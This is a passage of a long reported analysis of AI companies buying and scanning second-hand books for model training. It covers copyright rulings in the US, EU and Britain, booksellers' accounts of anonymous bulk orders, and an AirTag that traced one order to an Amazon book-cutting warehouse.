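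### Other American rulings since

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same district. Authors had sued Meta for training its models on pirated books, and Meta won. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) quotes Chhabria's view that training on protected works without permission would nevertheless be illegal "in most cases". His concern was market dilution. He reasons in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* that a model can produce endless competing books at almost no cost, which weakens the market for the works it learned from and so reduces people's incentive to write. Meta won because these authors had not presented enough evidence of such harm.

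Alsup had dismissed the same worry with his comparison to schoolchildren. If other judges follow Chhabria, destroying the paper will do little to help a developer, because the harm in his theory comes from the model's output and is the same whether the developer pulped, kept or returned the book.

The first appeal ruling on AI training went against the AI developer on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* for three judges of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. The lower court had found that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes. The appeal judges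 agreed that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

ROSS's tool returned passages from existing judgments and, unlike a chatbot, wrote nothing new. Alsup had already declined to follow the lower court's decision for that reason, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves also stressed the difference. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the ruling to come up in chatbot cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. In the book trade, the ruling will probably matter most for specialist titles. A publisher of legal commentaries would have a stronger claim against a developer that scanned them to build a legal research tool than against one that used them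 among millions of other books for a general chatbot.

The next important decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing the defendants' requests for judgment without a trial. The Alliance argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on Bartz and Kadrey and that a real market for training licences now exists. Alsup had said that authors have no right to such a market even if one develops. If Stein disagrees, a developer that trains on second-hand books without a licence could be liable for the unpaid licence fee, whether or not it destroyed the paper copies. Stein has to follow the Google, Texaco, ReDigi and Internet Archive decisions because they all come from the appeals court above him, while Alsup could choose which to follow.

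### The European Union and Ireland

European law has no general fair-use rule. Copying has to fit one of a closed list of exceptions, and scanning a book counts as reproduction there too. *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026), by Jannis Lennartz on Verfassungsblog, applies the list to used books. The relevant exception is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Lennartz writes that lawyers now generally accept AI training as a form of it. Companies can use the exception if they have lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not opted out.

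New books often carry an opt-out notice near the front, but a book printed in 1985 has none because the text-mining exception did not exist then. Publishers can opt out in other ways, such as a public declaration that covers their older titles, but some publishers have closed and some authors have died. Used books may therefore be easier to mine lawfully than new ones. This gives buyers a reason to prefer books from before about 2019, separate from the wish to avoid AI-written text, for which the cutoff is around 2022.

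It is less certain whether a second-hand copy provides lawful access. Lennartz thinks a broad reading of "lawfully accessible" is possible but doubts that it would respect authors' fundamental rights. The directive also lets a company keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to store everything forever. Nothing in Article 4 depends on destroying the original, so a company in Germany or Ireland could scan books faster by cutting them up but would gain no legal advantage.

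In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics a model had memorised and could reproduce were copies, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. This was a first-instance decision about lyrics, but the reasoning could apply to a book that a model can reproduce.

### Britain

Britain left the EU without adopting Article 4. Its own exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that scanned copyrighted books there to train a commercial model would normally need permission, even if it destroyed the paper copies.

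The main British ruling shows that a copyright claim can depend on where the copying happens. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's fallback argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the judge found that the model did not store the pictures.

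### Books bought in Europe and scanned in America

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a book is scanned generally governs the scan. A dealer in Galway or Leipzig who sells a used book doesn't copy it, and neither does the firm that ships it. Importing the book into the United States is normally lawful too. In Kirtsaeng v. Wiley, which Alsup cited on pricing, a student had resold textbooks bought cheaply abroad, and the Supreme Court held that the first-sale rule protected him. If the book is scanned in the United States, US fair use law applies even if the author and publisher are German.

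Hyland reports that the bulk orders increasingly go to European addresses and then travel to the United States in containers. That route makes legal sense for a developer that wants to rely on Alsup's ruling. But it is weak evidence of that motive, because an American company with American scanning contractors would ship the books to the United States anyway.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs, and its preamble extends this duty to training done elsewhere. But the policy has no effect on an old book if nobody has opted out on its behalf.

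## What booksellers report about bulk orders

The documents from the Anthropic case stop in 2025, so the best witnesses to the 2026 orders are the dealers who packed the books. A dealer sees only a list of titles, a buyer's name, a payment and a delivery address. Dealers' accounts are good evidence of what the buyers wanted, but weaker evidence of who they were or what they did with the books.

### Germany, Switzerland and Austria

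Michael Ströter, a retired bookseller from Bielefeld who still sells second-hand books as a hobby, received the first of several orders from the Canadian company Zoom Books at 2.53 a.m. on 30 April. Bergt reported in *Kaufen, scannen, füttern* (2026) that Zoom Books describes itself as North America's leading book recycling company. It buys books, accepts donations, sells what it can and recycles the rest, and its markets are the United States and Canada. Bergt wondered why the company would want fairly specialised books in German. Some dealers suspected fraud. Ströter, who sells three books on a good day, cancelled the orders, according to *AI training using second-hand books*, a Praxis Psychologie Berlin blog post that summarises the German coverage.

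Matthias Wagner, who has a bookshop in Berlin's Köpenick district, got his first order on a Saturday in May, for a 1980 biography of Bismarck. Orders for a screenwriting guide and an illustrated book on birds of prey followed, and some orders came only minutes apart. The books went to Chicago, according to HEIST's *Is an Unknown AI Buying Up Rare Berlin Books, Then Destroying Them?* (2026), which relays an interview by the Berlin broadcaster rbb. Wagner called the income "a nice little bonus" and said everyone in the trade knew it wouldn't last.

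Other orders were much larger, reaching 1,000 copies from one dealer in Tischer's report. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) values the mass orders in Berlin at €10,000 to €50,000, which would be 1,000 to 5,000 books at €10 each.

An unnamed German dealer told the Swiss broadcaster SRF about orders for single copies of unsold non-fiction with ISBNs. From early May, the orders reached the dealer's online shop between three and five in the morning. The dealer asked colleagues and found an online trade forum full of identical reports. The account isn't entirely consistent, because SRF also lists fiction among the purchases. SRF also reports an intermediate depot on the Czech-German border for orders inside the EU.

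The orders arrived between three and five in the morning in Germany, which is nine to eleven in the evening in Toronto, so the hour may mean little, though it made a strong impression on reporters. Orders that arrive minutes apart suggest that the buyer uses software, as does the reliance on ISBNs, but ordinary resellers use software too.

Swiss dealers also noticed conspicuous orders from a Canadian company, as Hubacher reported in June. The evidence for Austria is thin. GeekWeek included the country in its list, but the Austrian newspaper Heute's article from the end of August, *Deshalb kaufen KI-Firmen jetzt deutsche Buchläden leer* (2026), has a headline and introduction about German shops.

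### The Netherlands and Luxembourg

The Dutch case involves a different company, 2077AI, which asked for prices before buying anything. Pieter de Vries, who sells old and rare books in Haarlem, received an email from a woman called Natalia or Nataly (accounts differ) who said she worked for 2077AI. NL Times' *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (2026) describes 2077AI as a Singapore company and quotes the email, which announced a project to collect books "in multiple languages, currently mainly in English". The attached spreadsheet listed 3,001 titles by ISBN. She asked him to check them against his stock, quote prices and estimate the cost of shipping to China.

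De Vries gave the email and the spreadsheet to Sataua, who found that most of the titles dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley, Routledge and Oxford University Press. The subjects ranged from business and education to engineering and medicine. The list also included older books, among them a 1999 volume on geomechanics.

De Vries rarely gets orders by email, and never for more than one book. He took the message for spam or phishing and stopped reading after a few lines. Several other Dutch antiquarian dealers received the same request and thought it was a scam. The email didn't mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions, so any account of the request's purpose is a guess based on the company's name and the length of the list. The list is evidence only of what somebody wanted to buy, because these dealers ignored the request.

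The German dealers say Zoom Books bought from them without enquiring first, but NL Times groups them with dealers in Switzerland and Spain as having received nearly identical requests.

Hans Fellner, a bookseller in Luxembourg, received a night-time order in the spring for 30 to 40 books, placed in several stages by a Canadian company with a delivery address in the United States. About 90 percent of his orders are for a single book. He found the mix of titles suspicious and refused the order, then looked up the company and learned that it had also contacted other dealers. Tageblatt's *KI-Unternehmen bestellen massenweise antiquarische Bücher* (2026) doesn't name the company in its opening, but the newspaper tagged the article "Zoom Books".

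### Britain and Ireland

David Tobin of Walden Books in north London noticed the change in about June. The titles he sold included the second volume of *A Biographical Dictionary of Jersey*, a pictorial book called *The Nootkan Indian* and a history of St Mary's College from 1899 to 1974. He had been trying to sell some of these books for 25 years, and even charity shops wouldn't take them. As Bright reports in *Second hand bookdealers report boom in titles ‘nobody wanted' to feed A.I*, several overseas companies bought them one at a time, paying postage on each and not using the discount that specialist book sites give dealers. Tobin sent the books to a forwarding agent in Canada, just across the border from Detroit. The agent would not tell him where they went next because of "some sort of nondisclosure agreement".

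Barter Books normally sells 2,000 to 3,000 books a week. Fast Company Middle East reports that the bookseller received an order for that many in a single day from a company in Canada. Its founder, Stuart Manley, has said he doesn't know where the books are going.

Antiquarian specialists saw much less of this. Brian Lake of Jarndyce in Bloomsbury told Bright that he had received one such order, for one of the shop's own old catalogues.

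In Ireland, Kennys of Galway received an order for 5,000 books. According to the Irish Times, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Independent bookstores in Europe receive suspicious orders for thousands of books*, Tomás Kenny said the order included good non-fiction such as *A History of Connemara* alongside *The Eddie Hobbs Guide to your SSIA*, a guide to an Irish savings scheme. Hyland reports that MW Books in nearby Claregalway also had bulk orders, which tend to arrive by email late at night, and that nobody haggles. Neither account names the buyer.

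### The United States

American dealers probably saw the orders first. On a forum run by Alibris, an online marketplace for used books, one seller asked whether others had noticed more automatic purchases since the end of 2025. Mike Feldman, Alibris's director of client services, confirmed the bulk buying but did not name the buyers. The technology news site TechSpot quotes his reply: "We have a couple of new bulk buyers that are scooping up trade books".

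Jessica DuPont of Half Moon Books in Troy, New York, used to get one or two orders a month through Alibris. In March 2026 she began to get as many as 60 a day, from buyers with names such as Green Parrot Project, Blue Finch Project and Scan PB. As Edwards reports in *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (2026), the buyers wanted obscure academic books, including commentaries on the Greek philosopher Theophrastus and essays on Plato's view of education. DuPont believed they had split their purchases into fake individual orders to hide where the books were going, and she thought the extra packaging was very wasteful.

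*AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* (Dow Jones), the English version of the Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz translated, opens with James Payne, a rare-book dealer in Brooklyn who was selling books such as *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy* and *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*. The buyers in the article include Green Parrot, Blue Finch and a Red Sparrow Project. They ordered dozens or hundreds of books at a time on unrelated subjects and had them sent to logistics warehouses. Mike Floreani, a Texas divorce lawyer who sells books online, filled orders that included a Victorian novel, a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure and a book about a Swedish comedy team of the 1960s.

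The book on medieval marriage also appears in Hyland's article on the Irish orders, published 12 days after the American article. Hyland probably borrowed the example, though two buyers may have wanted the same book. Dealers in many countries describe similar orders, but some of the similarity comes from journalists reading one another's articles.

### Japan and other countries

The Japanese account is at least third-hand. Lewis (2026), in *I colossi dell'AI distruggono i libri*, quotes an article in the Italian magazine Guerre di Rete, which relied on Japanese news outlets. According to the article, some second-hand shops had sold five times as much as usual, in orders of several hundred volumes. All of the orders went to one logistics centre in Okayama prefecture, and more than 50 tonnes of books went from there to the United States. Nobody had confirmed who the final buyer was, and the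 account has no information about the kinds of book involved. If a book weighs 200 to 500 grams, 50 tonnes is 100,000 to 250,000 books.

Canadian shops have been deciding how to handle bulk orders, as Maimann reports in *Used bookstores navigate ‘suspicious’ bulk orders amid AI book-shredding fears* (2026). Scott Brown, a dealer in Portland, Oregon, has written the fullest insider description of the trade. He relays a South African dealer's account of selling Afrikaans poetry, apartheid history, local histories and many cookery and military titles. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, Brown estimates that thousands of small shops around the world have received anonymous orders.

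### How many books

SRF did not report how its unnamed dealer estimated 700,000 titles in Germany and three million worldwide. Later articles that repeat these figures provide no further evidence for them.

The German figure of 700,000 is possible but looks high for actual sales. SRF broadcast its report on 17 June, seven weeks after Ströter's first order. To reach that total by then, 700 dealers would each have had to fill an order of 1,000 copies, the largest that Tischer mentions. Ströter, Wagner and Fellner had much smaller orders. The dealer may have meant the number of books on the buyer's list, or a forecast.

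The worldwide estimate of three million books could be too high or too low. Chuck Roberts, who owns the American dealer Wonder Book, asked on his blog whether his business alone would sell a million. If a few sellers each sold that many, three million would look low. Only the total for the Okayama shipments is based on a measurement, and it covers one warehouse in one country.

### Recycling, resale or training

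According to SRF, Zoom Books categorically denies the accusations and says it bought the books as part of its normal recycling and trading business.

Recycling alone can't explain the purchases, because a book is worth only a few cents as waste paper, far less than a shop's price plus postage from Berlin to Chicago. A recycling company might pulp the books it failed to resell, but it would have to expect to resell most of what it bought.

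Resale is a more serious possibility. Large resellers use software to order by ISBN, and a reseller filling gaps in its catalogue might want just one copy of each title. SRF also mentions warehouse photographs of books thrown carelessly into big crates, which no dealer would do, but the photographs prove little about a company that handles cheap books in bulk. To make a profit, though, a reseller has to find someone who will pay more than the book and postage cost. Zoom Books sells in the United States and Canada, where demand for a German guide to screenwriting must be close to zero. SRF's dealer thought resale was out of the question because the books were worthless.

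The American and British buyers' indifference to price is even harder to explain if they planned to resell the books. DuPont raised her prices by 10 percent and the orders kept coming. Tobin's buyers ignored a discount they could have had by asking, and he thought they were losing a lot of money. Institutions stocking a new library also order thousands of books at once, but Tom's Hardware notes that they often negotiate. They would also have little use for *Pass Your Driving Test, 2018 Edition*, which was in the Berlin orders.

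A developer that wants the text for a model can ignore all this, because it never has to sell the book. It would accept an outdated manual or a school history as readily as any other book, and it would want only one copy of each title. Names on some of the orders also suggest scanning. One of DuPont's buyers was called Scan PB, and the shipping details on one of Brown's orders contained the word "SCAN". Companies also scan books for search tools and archives, so training is a further inference. That inference is stronger for some of the American orders, because 404 Media tracked a parcel to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas.

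The case against Zoom Books is weaker than the case about the American orders. It rests mainly on the fact that the titles are odd and have no market. The company's denial could be accurate in a narrow sense even if the dealers were right about where the books ended up, since a business that resells books to an AI developer is still trading in books. But no dealer has produced evidence that Zoom Books has such a customer.

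### Old text or missing text

If the books do go into training, the orders may also show that the buyer wants more than text free of AI writing. A buyer who wanted only that could get common books from before 2022, which cost a few dollars and are sold by the pallet, without paying international postage on a biographical dictionary of Jersey.

Publication dates are weak evidence of whether the buyers avoid books published after 2022. The latest year among the dated titles that dealers have named is 2021, which fits such a cutoff. But most of these books had sat unsold for a long time, and stock that a dealer has held for 15 years can't include anything from 2024. Better evidence would come from a shop with plenty of recent stock where the buyers skipped everything published after 2022, but no dealer seems to have reported that.

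The 2077AI list comes closest to the cutoff, since 2020 and 2021 are the last two full years before it. But a buyer worried only about AI writing would have no reason to favour 2021 over 2011. The company may already have had a collection that ended around 2020 and wanted the newest books it could add without much risk of chatbot text. This is speculation, but it would explain both ends of the range.

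A search for undigitised text would explain the regional histories and the school chronicle. It is a poor explanation for the 2077AI list, because the big academic publishers sell most of their recent books as e-books, and for Floreani's Victorian novel, because volunteers and libraries put many Victorian novels online long ago.

Most of the accounts fit a mundane explanation, that the buyer has a long list of ISBNs and crosses off the titles it already owns. FlowingData quotes a dealer who told 404 Media that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Brown adds that Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN. A title would stay on such a list if the buyer had no legal copy, even if a pirated or licensed e-book existed somewhere, which would explain why the orders still include titles that are easy to find in digital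 form.

This would also explain why the titles are so obscure. A buyer with a list goes first to the biggest and cheapest sellers, and Brown reports that from the second half of 2025 demand exceeded what companies such as Better World Books and Thrift Books could supply. Small dealers would then get orders mainly for titles the big sellers didn't have. So the orders for books on medieval litigation and Italian oxygen treatment may be weak evidence of what text is most useful to a model.

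### Sales and prices

For many dealers, the orders brought in more money than they had seen in years. Payne's revenue roughly doubled from the year before. Floreani set a sales record three months in a row. Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales* reports, from a BBC interview, that a single order brought Barter Books as much as the shop usually takes in a week.

DuPont gives the most complete figures. She made about $38,000 in two months before the orders stopped. That was after Alibris took its 20 percent commission, so the buyers had paid about $47,500. She never received more than 60 orders in a day, so the average order must have been more than about $13. She'd had a very bad 2025, and the money let her keep two assistants.

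Brown sold only four books to buyers he believes were AI companies, but they brought in $439 before commissions. Three were specialist works that he wouldn't normally stock, on metals analysis and the languages of the Pacific and Indonesia. The fourth was a first edition of a children's book, *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, priced at $150.

No trade association or marketplace seems to have published figures on how the orders have affected overall prices. DuPont's 10% increase shows only that one seller could charge these buyers more. Customers can also end up paying more without any dealer raising a price. Brown's copy of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah* was the cheapest on AbeBooks, another marketplace, so once it sold, the next customer had to pay more. This effect would be greatest for books with few copies on sale and negligible for bestsellers.

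### Dead stock and refused orders

Used-book dealers keep stock far longer than other shops do, and they were close to throwing away much of what they sold in these orders. One bookseller told Brown that 80 percent of the books the shop had sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years and were almost certainly headed for the dumpster or charity. The South African dealer would otherwise have had to dump most of what he or she sold. Floreani, who had thought of taking some of his books to the recycling centre, said they were "categorically" not cultural artifacts.

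Brown's informal survey of booksellers may be the only one published. It has no percentages, and the respondents were colleagues he could reach, so it gives just a rough sense of opinion in the trade. Most comments expressed distaste. One bookseller said they would hate to send good books to be destroyed, and another found the sales "ultimately an unsatisfying set of transactions".

Despite that distaste, few dealers seem to have refused every order. Fellner and Ströter turned the orders down, and Lake knew of a colleague who refused one worth several thousand pounds. One marketplace seller told Brown that cancelling orders had badly damaged their fulfilment rating, which measures how reliably a seller sends what customers have paid for.

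Most of the dealers Brown heard from sought a middle course, selling ordinary stock and holding back books that mattered as objects. The shop with the 15-year-old stock had cancelled orders for several titles it considered too rare or important. Brown would not send an inscribed copy of Ray Bradbury's *Futuria Fantasia*, though it was listed for only $90, because he had known its late owner and was sure the man would not have wanted it cut up. He asked another seller to supply an unsigned copy instead. "If we're going to save the signed copies, we have to sacrifice the unsigned," he told the Wall Street Journal.

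This only works when there is another copy to send. A bookseller worried about an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism, and Brown saw a case both for selling it and for keeping it. A model gives more weight to views that appear often in its training text, so holding back unusual and radical books would make it even more conventional. But selling the book might deprive a future reader of the chance to find it.

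### Hidden buyers and books that don't come back

The marketplaces make it difficult for dealers to choose their buyers. When DuPont asked Alibris about the orders, it told her that they came from a new client and, when she pressed, admitted that it didn't know where the books ended up. Tobin's forwarding agent was bound to secrecy. A dealer who would sell to a reader or a library but not to a scanning operation has little to go on except a strange name, a warehouse address and a list of titles with no apparent connection. The New York Times reported on 3 December that many of the buyers were still unidentified, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

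SRF raises a longer-term worry about the second-hand trade, which it calls a circulating library because a book can return to a dealer and be resold when its owner moves house or dies. If a dealer sells a book to a scanning company that pulps it, the dealer earns one sale, but the trade loses the chance to sell that copy again.

How much the destruction of a book matters depends on what would otherwise have happened to it. If the shop in Brown's survey is typical, about four in five of the copies were unlikely to sell, and the loss is mainly in the remaining fifth. But a charity or another dealer may pick up a book that a shop discards. The buyers also reached many shops in the same few months. If each shop holds one of the last few copies of a title for sale, the title may disappear from the market even when every shop makes a sensible decision about its own unsold stock, though libraries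 may still have copies.

Allan Stypeck, whose Second Story Books near Washington has 75,000 books online, is in talks to sell directly to one of the bulk buyers. He worries that he may be taking the last copy of a scarce title out of circulation. He also told the Wall Street Journal that the books' new use is probably "totally contradictory to the longevity of my business".

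## What tracking, sales pages and company statements reveal about the buyers

Booksellers could describe the orders but couldn't identify the buyers, because marketplaces such as Biblio hide customers' names. In July 2026, one bookseller got around this by using an Apple AirTag, a $29 tracker that reports its position through nearby iPhones.

### The tracked book

The seller, to whom 404 Media granted anonymity, had received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio and suspected that an AI company was behind it. The reporter Emanuel Maiberg supplied the AirTag, which the seller put in one of the books.

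The book flew from California to Milwaukee. Later that day it reached a warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin, owned by Trifinity, a shipping and distribution company, where it stayed for about two weeks. Then it went west, apparently by truck. It passed Colorado Springs, spent a night at a truck stop in Grand Junction, Colorado, and arrived the next day at LAS8, an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Travelling more than 1,500 miles east and then most of the way back makes sense if a forwarding company collects purchases from many sellers until it can fill a truck, but it would be a strange way to deliver a single order.

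Maiberg was confused at first because LAS8 mostly prints books to order for Amazon's customers, but the AirTag's signal came from the north end of the building. GeekWire's *How an AirTag planted by a reporter led to a secret Amazon* (2026) reports that employees on a workers' forum had described a separate operation there with its own code, VGT3. They wrote that some workers cut books while others received them and scanned the barcodes. The logo at the entrance shows a Tyrannosaurus rex holding an open book.

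Willison notes that the staff evidence in this first story came from online discussions between Amazon workers. Anonymous posts can be invented, but these are fairly credible because the workers were writing for one another and the tracker led to the same part of the same building. According to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book led to an Amazon book scanning*, workers also wrote that Amazon had run short of books earlier in the year and at one point had run out entirely. Some worried that the site would close.

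### Inside the Las Vegas site

The following week, 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* carried an interview with an employee who had unpacked books at VGT3. The books arrived in boxes or huge open cartons. Unpackers put them into plastic bins, and the next team scanned the barcodes to check whether Amazon needed each book and to remove duplicates. At the cutting stations, a worker slid each book under a covered blade and pressed a button. The loose pages went onto library carts, with pieces of cardboard that seemed to separate the books. They were then taken to one of 20 to 25 scanners that looked like cash-counting machines. Afterwards the pages went into a carton, mixed together.

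Amazon did not scan everything it received. Staff told the employee that duplicates and unwanted books went back to the vendors. But workers threw these books loose into cartons six or seven feet tall, and the employee doubted that anyone would sort through them. Some books may therefore be ruined without being scanned.

Amazon has published no output figures for the site, but the number of scanners gives a rough upper limit. At 100 pages a minute, with two shifts every weekday, 20 to 25 scanners could scan about 1.7 to 2.1 million 300-page books a year. Actual output is probably lower, since the employee said the workplace was disorganised and the process changed every day. At full speed, 20 scanners would finish the 1,000-book order in two and a half hours, so it isn't surprising that the site could run out of books.

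The employee said many of the books were brand new, especially at first, and some were still sealed, which doesn't fit well with the usual account of companies buying old books. Others looked like library discards. Boxes from London included books from the University of London and stapled government papers that had been presented to Parliament. The employee also saw many German and Russian books and whole pallets of Japanese ones.

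The Japanese pallets fit the report that 50 tonnes of books left Okayama for the United States, and the German books fit what German dealers suspected. But nobody has traced a shipment from either country to Las Vegas.

The books in new condition may not have been recent. The employee gave no publication dates, and a sealed copy could come from a publisher's unsold stock of 2015. Still, Amazon was evidently buying much more than the unsold stock of second-hand shops. GeekWire's explanation that the text "was never digitized" may be true of the tracked order but is unlikely to be true of pallets of new books, because publishers normally produce those from digital files.

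### What Amazon uses the scans for

The evidence that Amazon cuts up and scans books at VGT3 is good, but the evidence that it does so to train AI is less direct. Staff at first heard that the scans were for Kindle, Amazon's e-book reader. The employee didn't believe this, because of copyright, and then "saw it was for AI", but did not explain how they found out.

Amazon gave 404 Media, GeekWire and the technology site Ars Technica the same one-sentence statement. In it, the company acknowledges buying books commercially "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use", but doesn't mention scanning, destruction or AI.

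Amazon might have other uses for the books. GeekWire considers Search Inside the Book, a feature that lets shoppers look through a book's pages, but reports that it runs on files from publishers. Amazon might also want to reprint the books, since it has a printing operation in the same building. But it would need permission to sell reprints or e-books of most titles with an ISBN, and hardly anyone would buy a new edition of a book that has sat unsold for 20 years. Training needs no permission under Judge Alsup's reasoning, and it doesn't depend on customers for individual titles. That makes training clearly the most likely explanation, although a private search index would also fit.

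### The limits of a single parcel

The AirTag showed that one book, sold to an anonymous customer, reached a building where Amazon destroys and scans books. The signal couldn't show what happened to the book there, and it may have been rejected as a duplicate. The route also doesn't establish who placed the order, which could have been Amazon or a supplier buying on its behalf. The other books in the order probably went there too, since the buyer had no obvious reason to split it up.

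The finding is much harder to extend to other orders. David Tobin's books went from London to a forwarding agent in Canada, and Matthias Wagner's went from Berlin to Chicago. Chicago is only about 60 miles from Kenosha, which may suggest a link, but it is also one of the main freight hubs in the United States. Buyers such as Zoom Books and the Green Parrot Project could be working for Amazon, another developer or several.

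More trackers would help. GeekWire compares Maiberg's method with that of the Basel Action Network, a Seattle nonprofit that began hiding trackers in discarded printers and monitors in 2014. The group tracked enough devices to report that nearly a third of them had left the country, and one AirTag can't provide a proportion. Thirty AirTags would cost $870, and sellers who spread them across orders from differently named buyers could find out whether the books all go to the same place.

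In a passage quoted by FlowingData, Maiberg also thought the barcode checks supported a theory popular among booksellers, that AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs to scan every printed book. The checks alone are weak evidence, because warehouse workers scan the barcodes on almost everything. The later interview is more helpful, because it describes staff using the barcodes to reject books that Amazon already had or didn't need. Someone building a library with one copy of each title would do the same, even if they weren't trying to include every book in the world.

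### ISBNdb's offer to AI developers

Before the tracking, the main published evidence about the current buyers' motives was a set of sales pages from ISBNdb, which offered to find printed books for AI developers in orders of 1,000 to one million. ISBNdb's database covers more than 111 million books, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books*.

"The world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf," its site said, in a passage that 404 Media quotes. The site described books as edited, authoritative, full of specialist knowledge and better structured than any collection of web pages. It also argued that old printed books are guaranteed to contain no AI-generated text, a claim that became the headline.

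ISBNdb also offered discretion. It told potential clients that "the optics problem is real", meaning that the public would dislike seeing an AI company buy and destroy books. An intermediary could keep the client's name off the orders. Buying books for AI developers was a plausible business for a company with a large list of ISBNs, since a developer would need such a list to decide what to order and avoid buying the same edition twice.

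News outlets soon reported the offer as actual purchases. PC Gamer's *AI companies are anonymously buying and destroying millions of books* said on 28 July that AI companies were using middlemen to avoid bad headlines. Tom's Hardware wrote that ISBNdb's orders ranged up to a million books in a single transaction, but conceded further down that there was no concrete proof of who was buying.

ISBNdb removed the pages. In a statement to Fortune, relayed by Sataua (2026) in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, the company said that it had never launched the service, that it had never bought or scanned books for AI companies, and that the pages had described an "exploratory concept". The article appeared on 31 July. The next day, the summary of Udinmwen's article still described a data broker that "quietly ships millions of rare books to AI labs for shredding".

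ISBNdb's denial is probably true, although the company had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the practice. Roeloffs (2026), in *なぜAnthropicなどAI企業は、古書を買い集め裁断し処分しているのか*, a Forbes article in Japanese translation, describes authors, archivists, historians and book lovers attacking technology companies online over it. But the denial is specific, and a single customer or supplier with an invoice could disprove it. Maiberg had found no evidence of a sale, and companies sometimes advertise a service before building it to see whether anyone enquires.

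### Sales pages as evidence of motive

Sellers choose arguments they expect customers to like, so the pages are some evidence that ISBNdb thought developers worried about AI-generated text, or could be persuaded to worry. But by its own account ISBNdb did not supply developers, so it was probably guessing at their motives rather than drawing on what customers had asked for.

Avoiding AI text was also only one of ISBNdb's arguments. Its argument about edited, authoritative writing is closer to the reasons in Anthropic's internal papers. In the parts quoted so far, Anthropic emphasizes good prose and never mentions contamination. A headline about AI companies wanting well-edited text would have had at least as much support.

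News coverage kept repeating the explanation after the offer had ended. In the August story on Amazon, Maiberg wrote in his own voice that a book printed before 2022 is sure to be free of AI text, and that AI text can make a model worse. He listed this after two other attractions, that much of the text in books isn't readily available online and that books are conveniently organised. GeekWire and The Next Web also gave the contamination argument, and The Next Web called it the "simple" cause of the demand for older print. Neither article quotes a buyer who gives that reason. The articles mostly combine ISBNdb's pitch with a general point about how models learn, so they don't independently confirm the motive, though someone who read them all could easily think they do. The general point could be correct even if it didn't lead to any orders.

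Buyers may still be trying to avoid AI-generated text. Developers read the research on model collapse, and a company could act on it without telling booksellers. The best test would be to check which books buyers reject. VGT3's staff check each barcode before cutting, and software can look up a book's publication date from its ISBN. If Amazon were avoiding AI text, its reject cartons should contain many books from 2023 onwards that aren't duplicates. The employee mentioned duplicates and books that Amazon didn't need, but didn't say why it didn't need them.

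### What other companies have said

Anthropic has said more than Amazon. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company buys books through regular commercial markets. Because the court papers end in 2025, this is useful evidence that the buying continued after that, although the present tense is Sataua's wording, not a direct quotation. Inquisitr, whose newsroom produces its stories with AI tools, reports that the spokesperson also told the BBC that obtaining books is common across the AI industry. That may well be true, but Anthropic benefits from presenting its conduct as normal, and the account names no other companies.

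xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has publicly made a denial like Anthropic's about rare books, according to Ars Technica as relayed by The Next Web. 2077AI, the company that sent Dutch dealers a list of 3,001 titles, presents itself as a non-profit foundation that builds open datasets, as SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) reports. If it intended to publish the text of those books, it could not rely on Alsup's argument about scans that never leave the company.

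The tracked parcel led to Amazon and the court papers concern Anthropic, so neither is evidence that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta destroyed printed books. Tom's Hardware reports that publishers recently sued Google, accusing it of using millions of copyrighted books to develop its Gemini models. OpenAI faces several copyright suits from authors and others. But a developer can copy a book without buying a printed one. Google scanned millions of library books years ago and returned them. If it is willing to train on those scans, it may have less need than its rivals to buy the same titles.

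### Anthropic's statement about rare books

Booksellers and reporters have treated Anthropic's denial as a limit on what the company will destroy, so its exact wording matters. Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are buying used books by the thousands* quotes the version given to the BBC: "none of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books". In Sataua's paraphrase, none of the programmes "acquire or destroy" such books.

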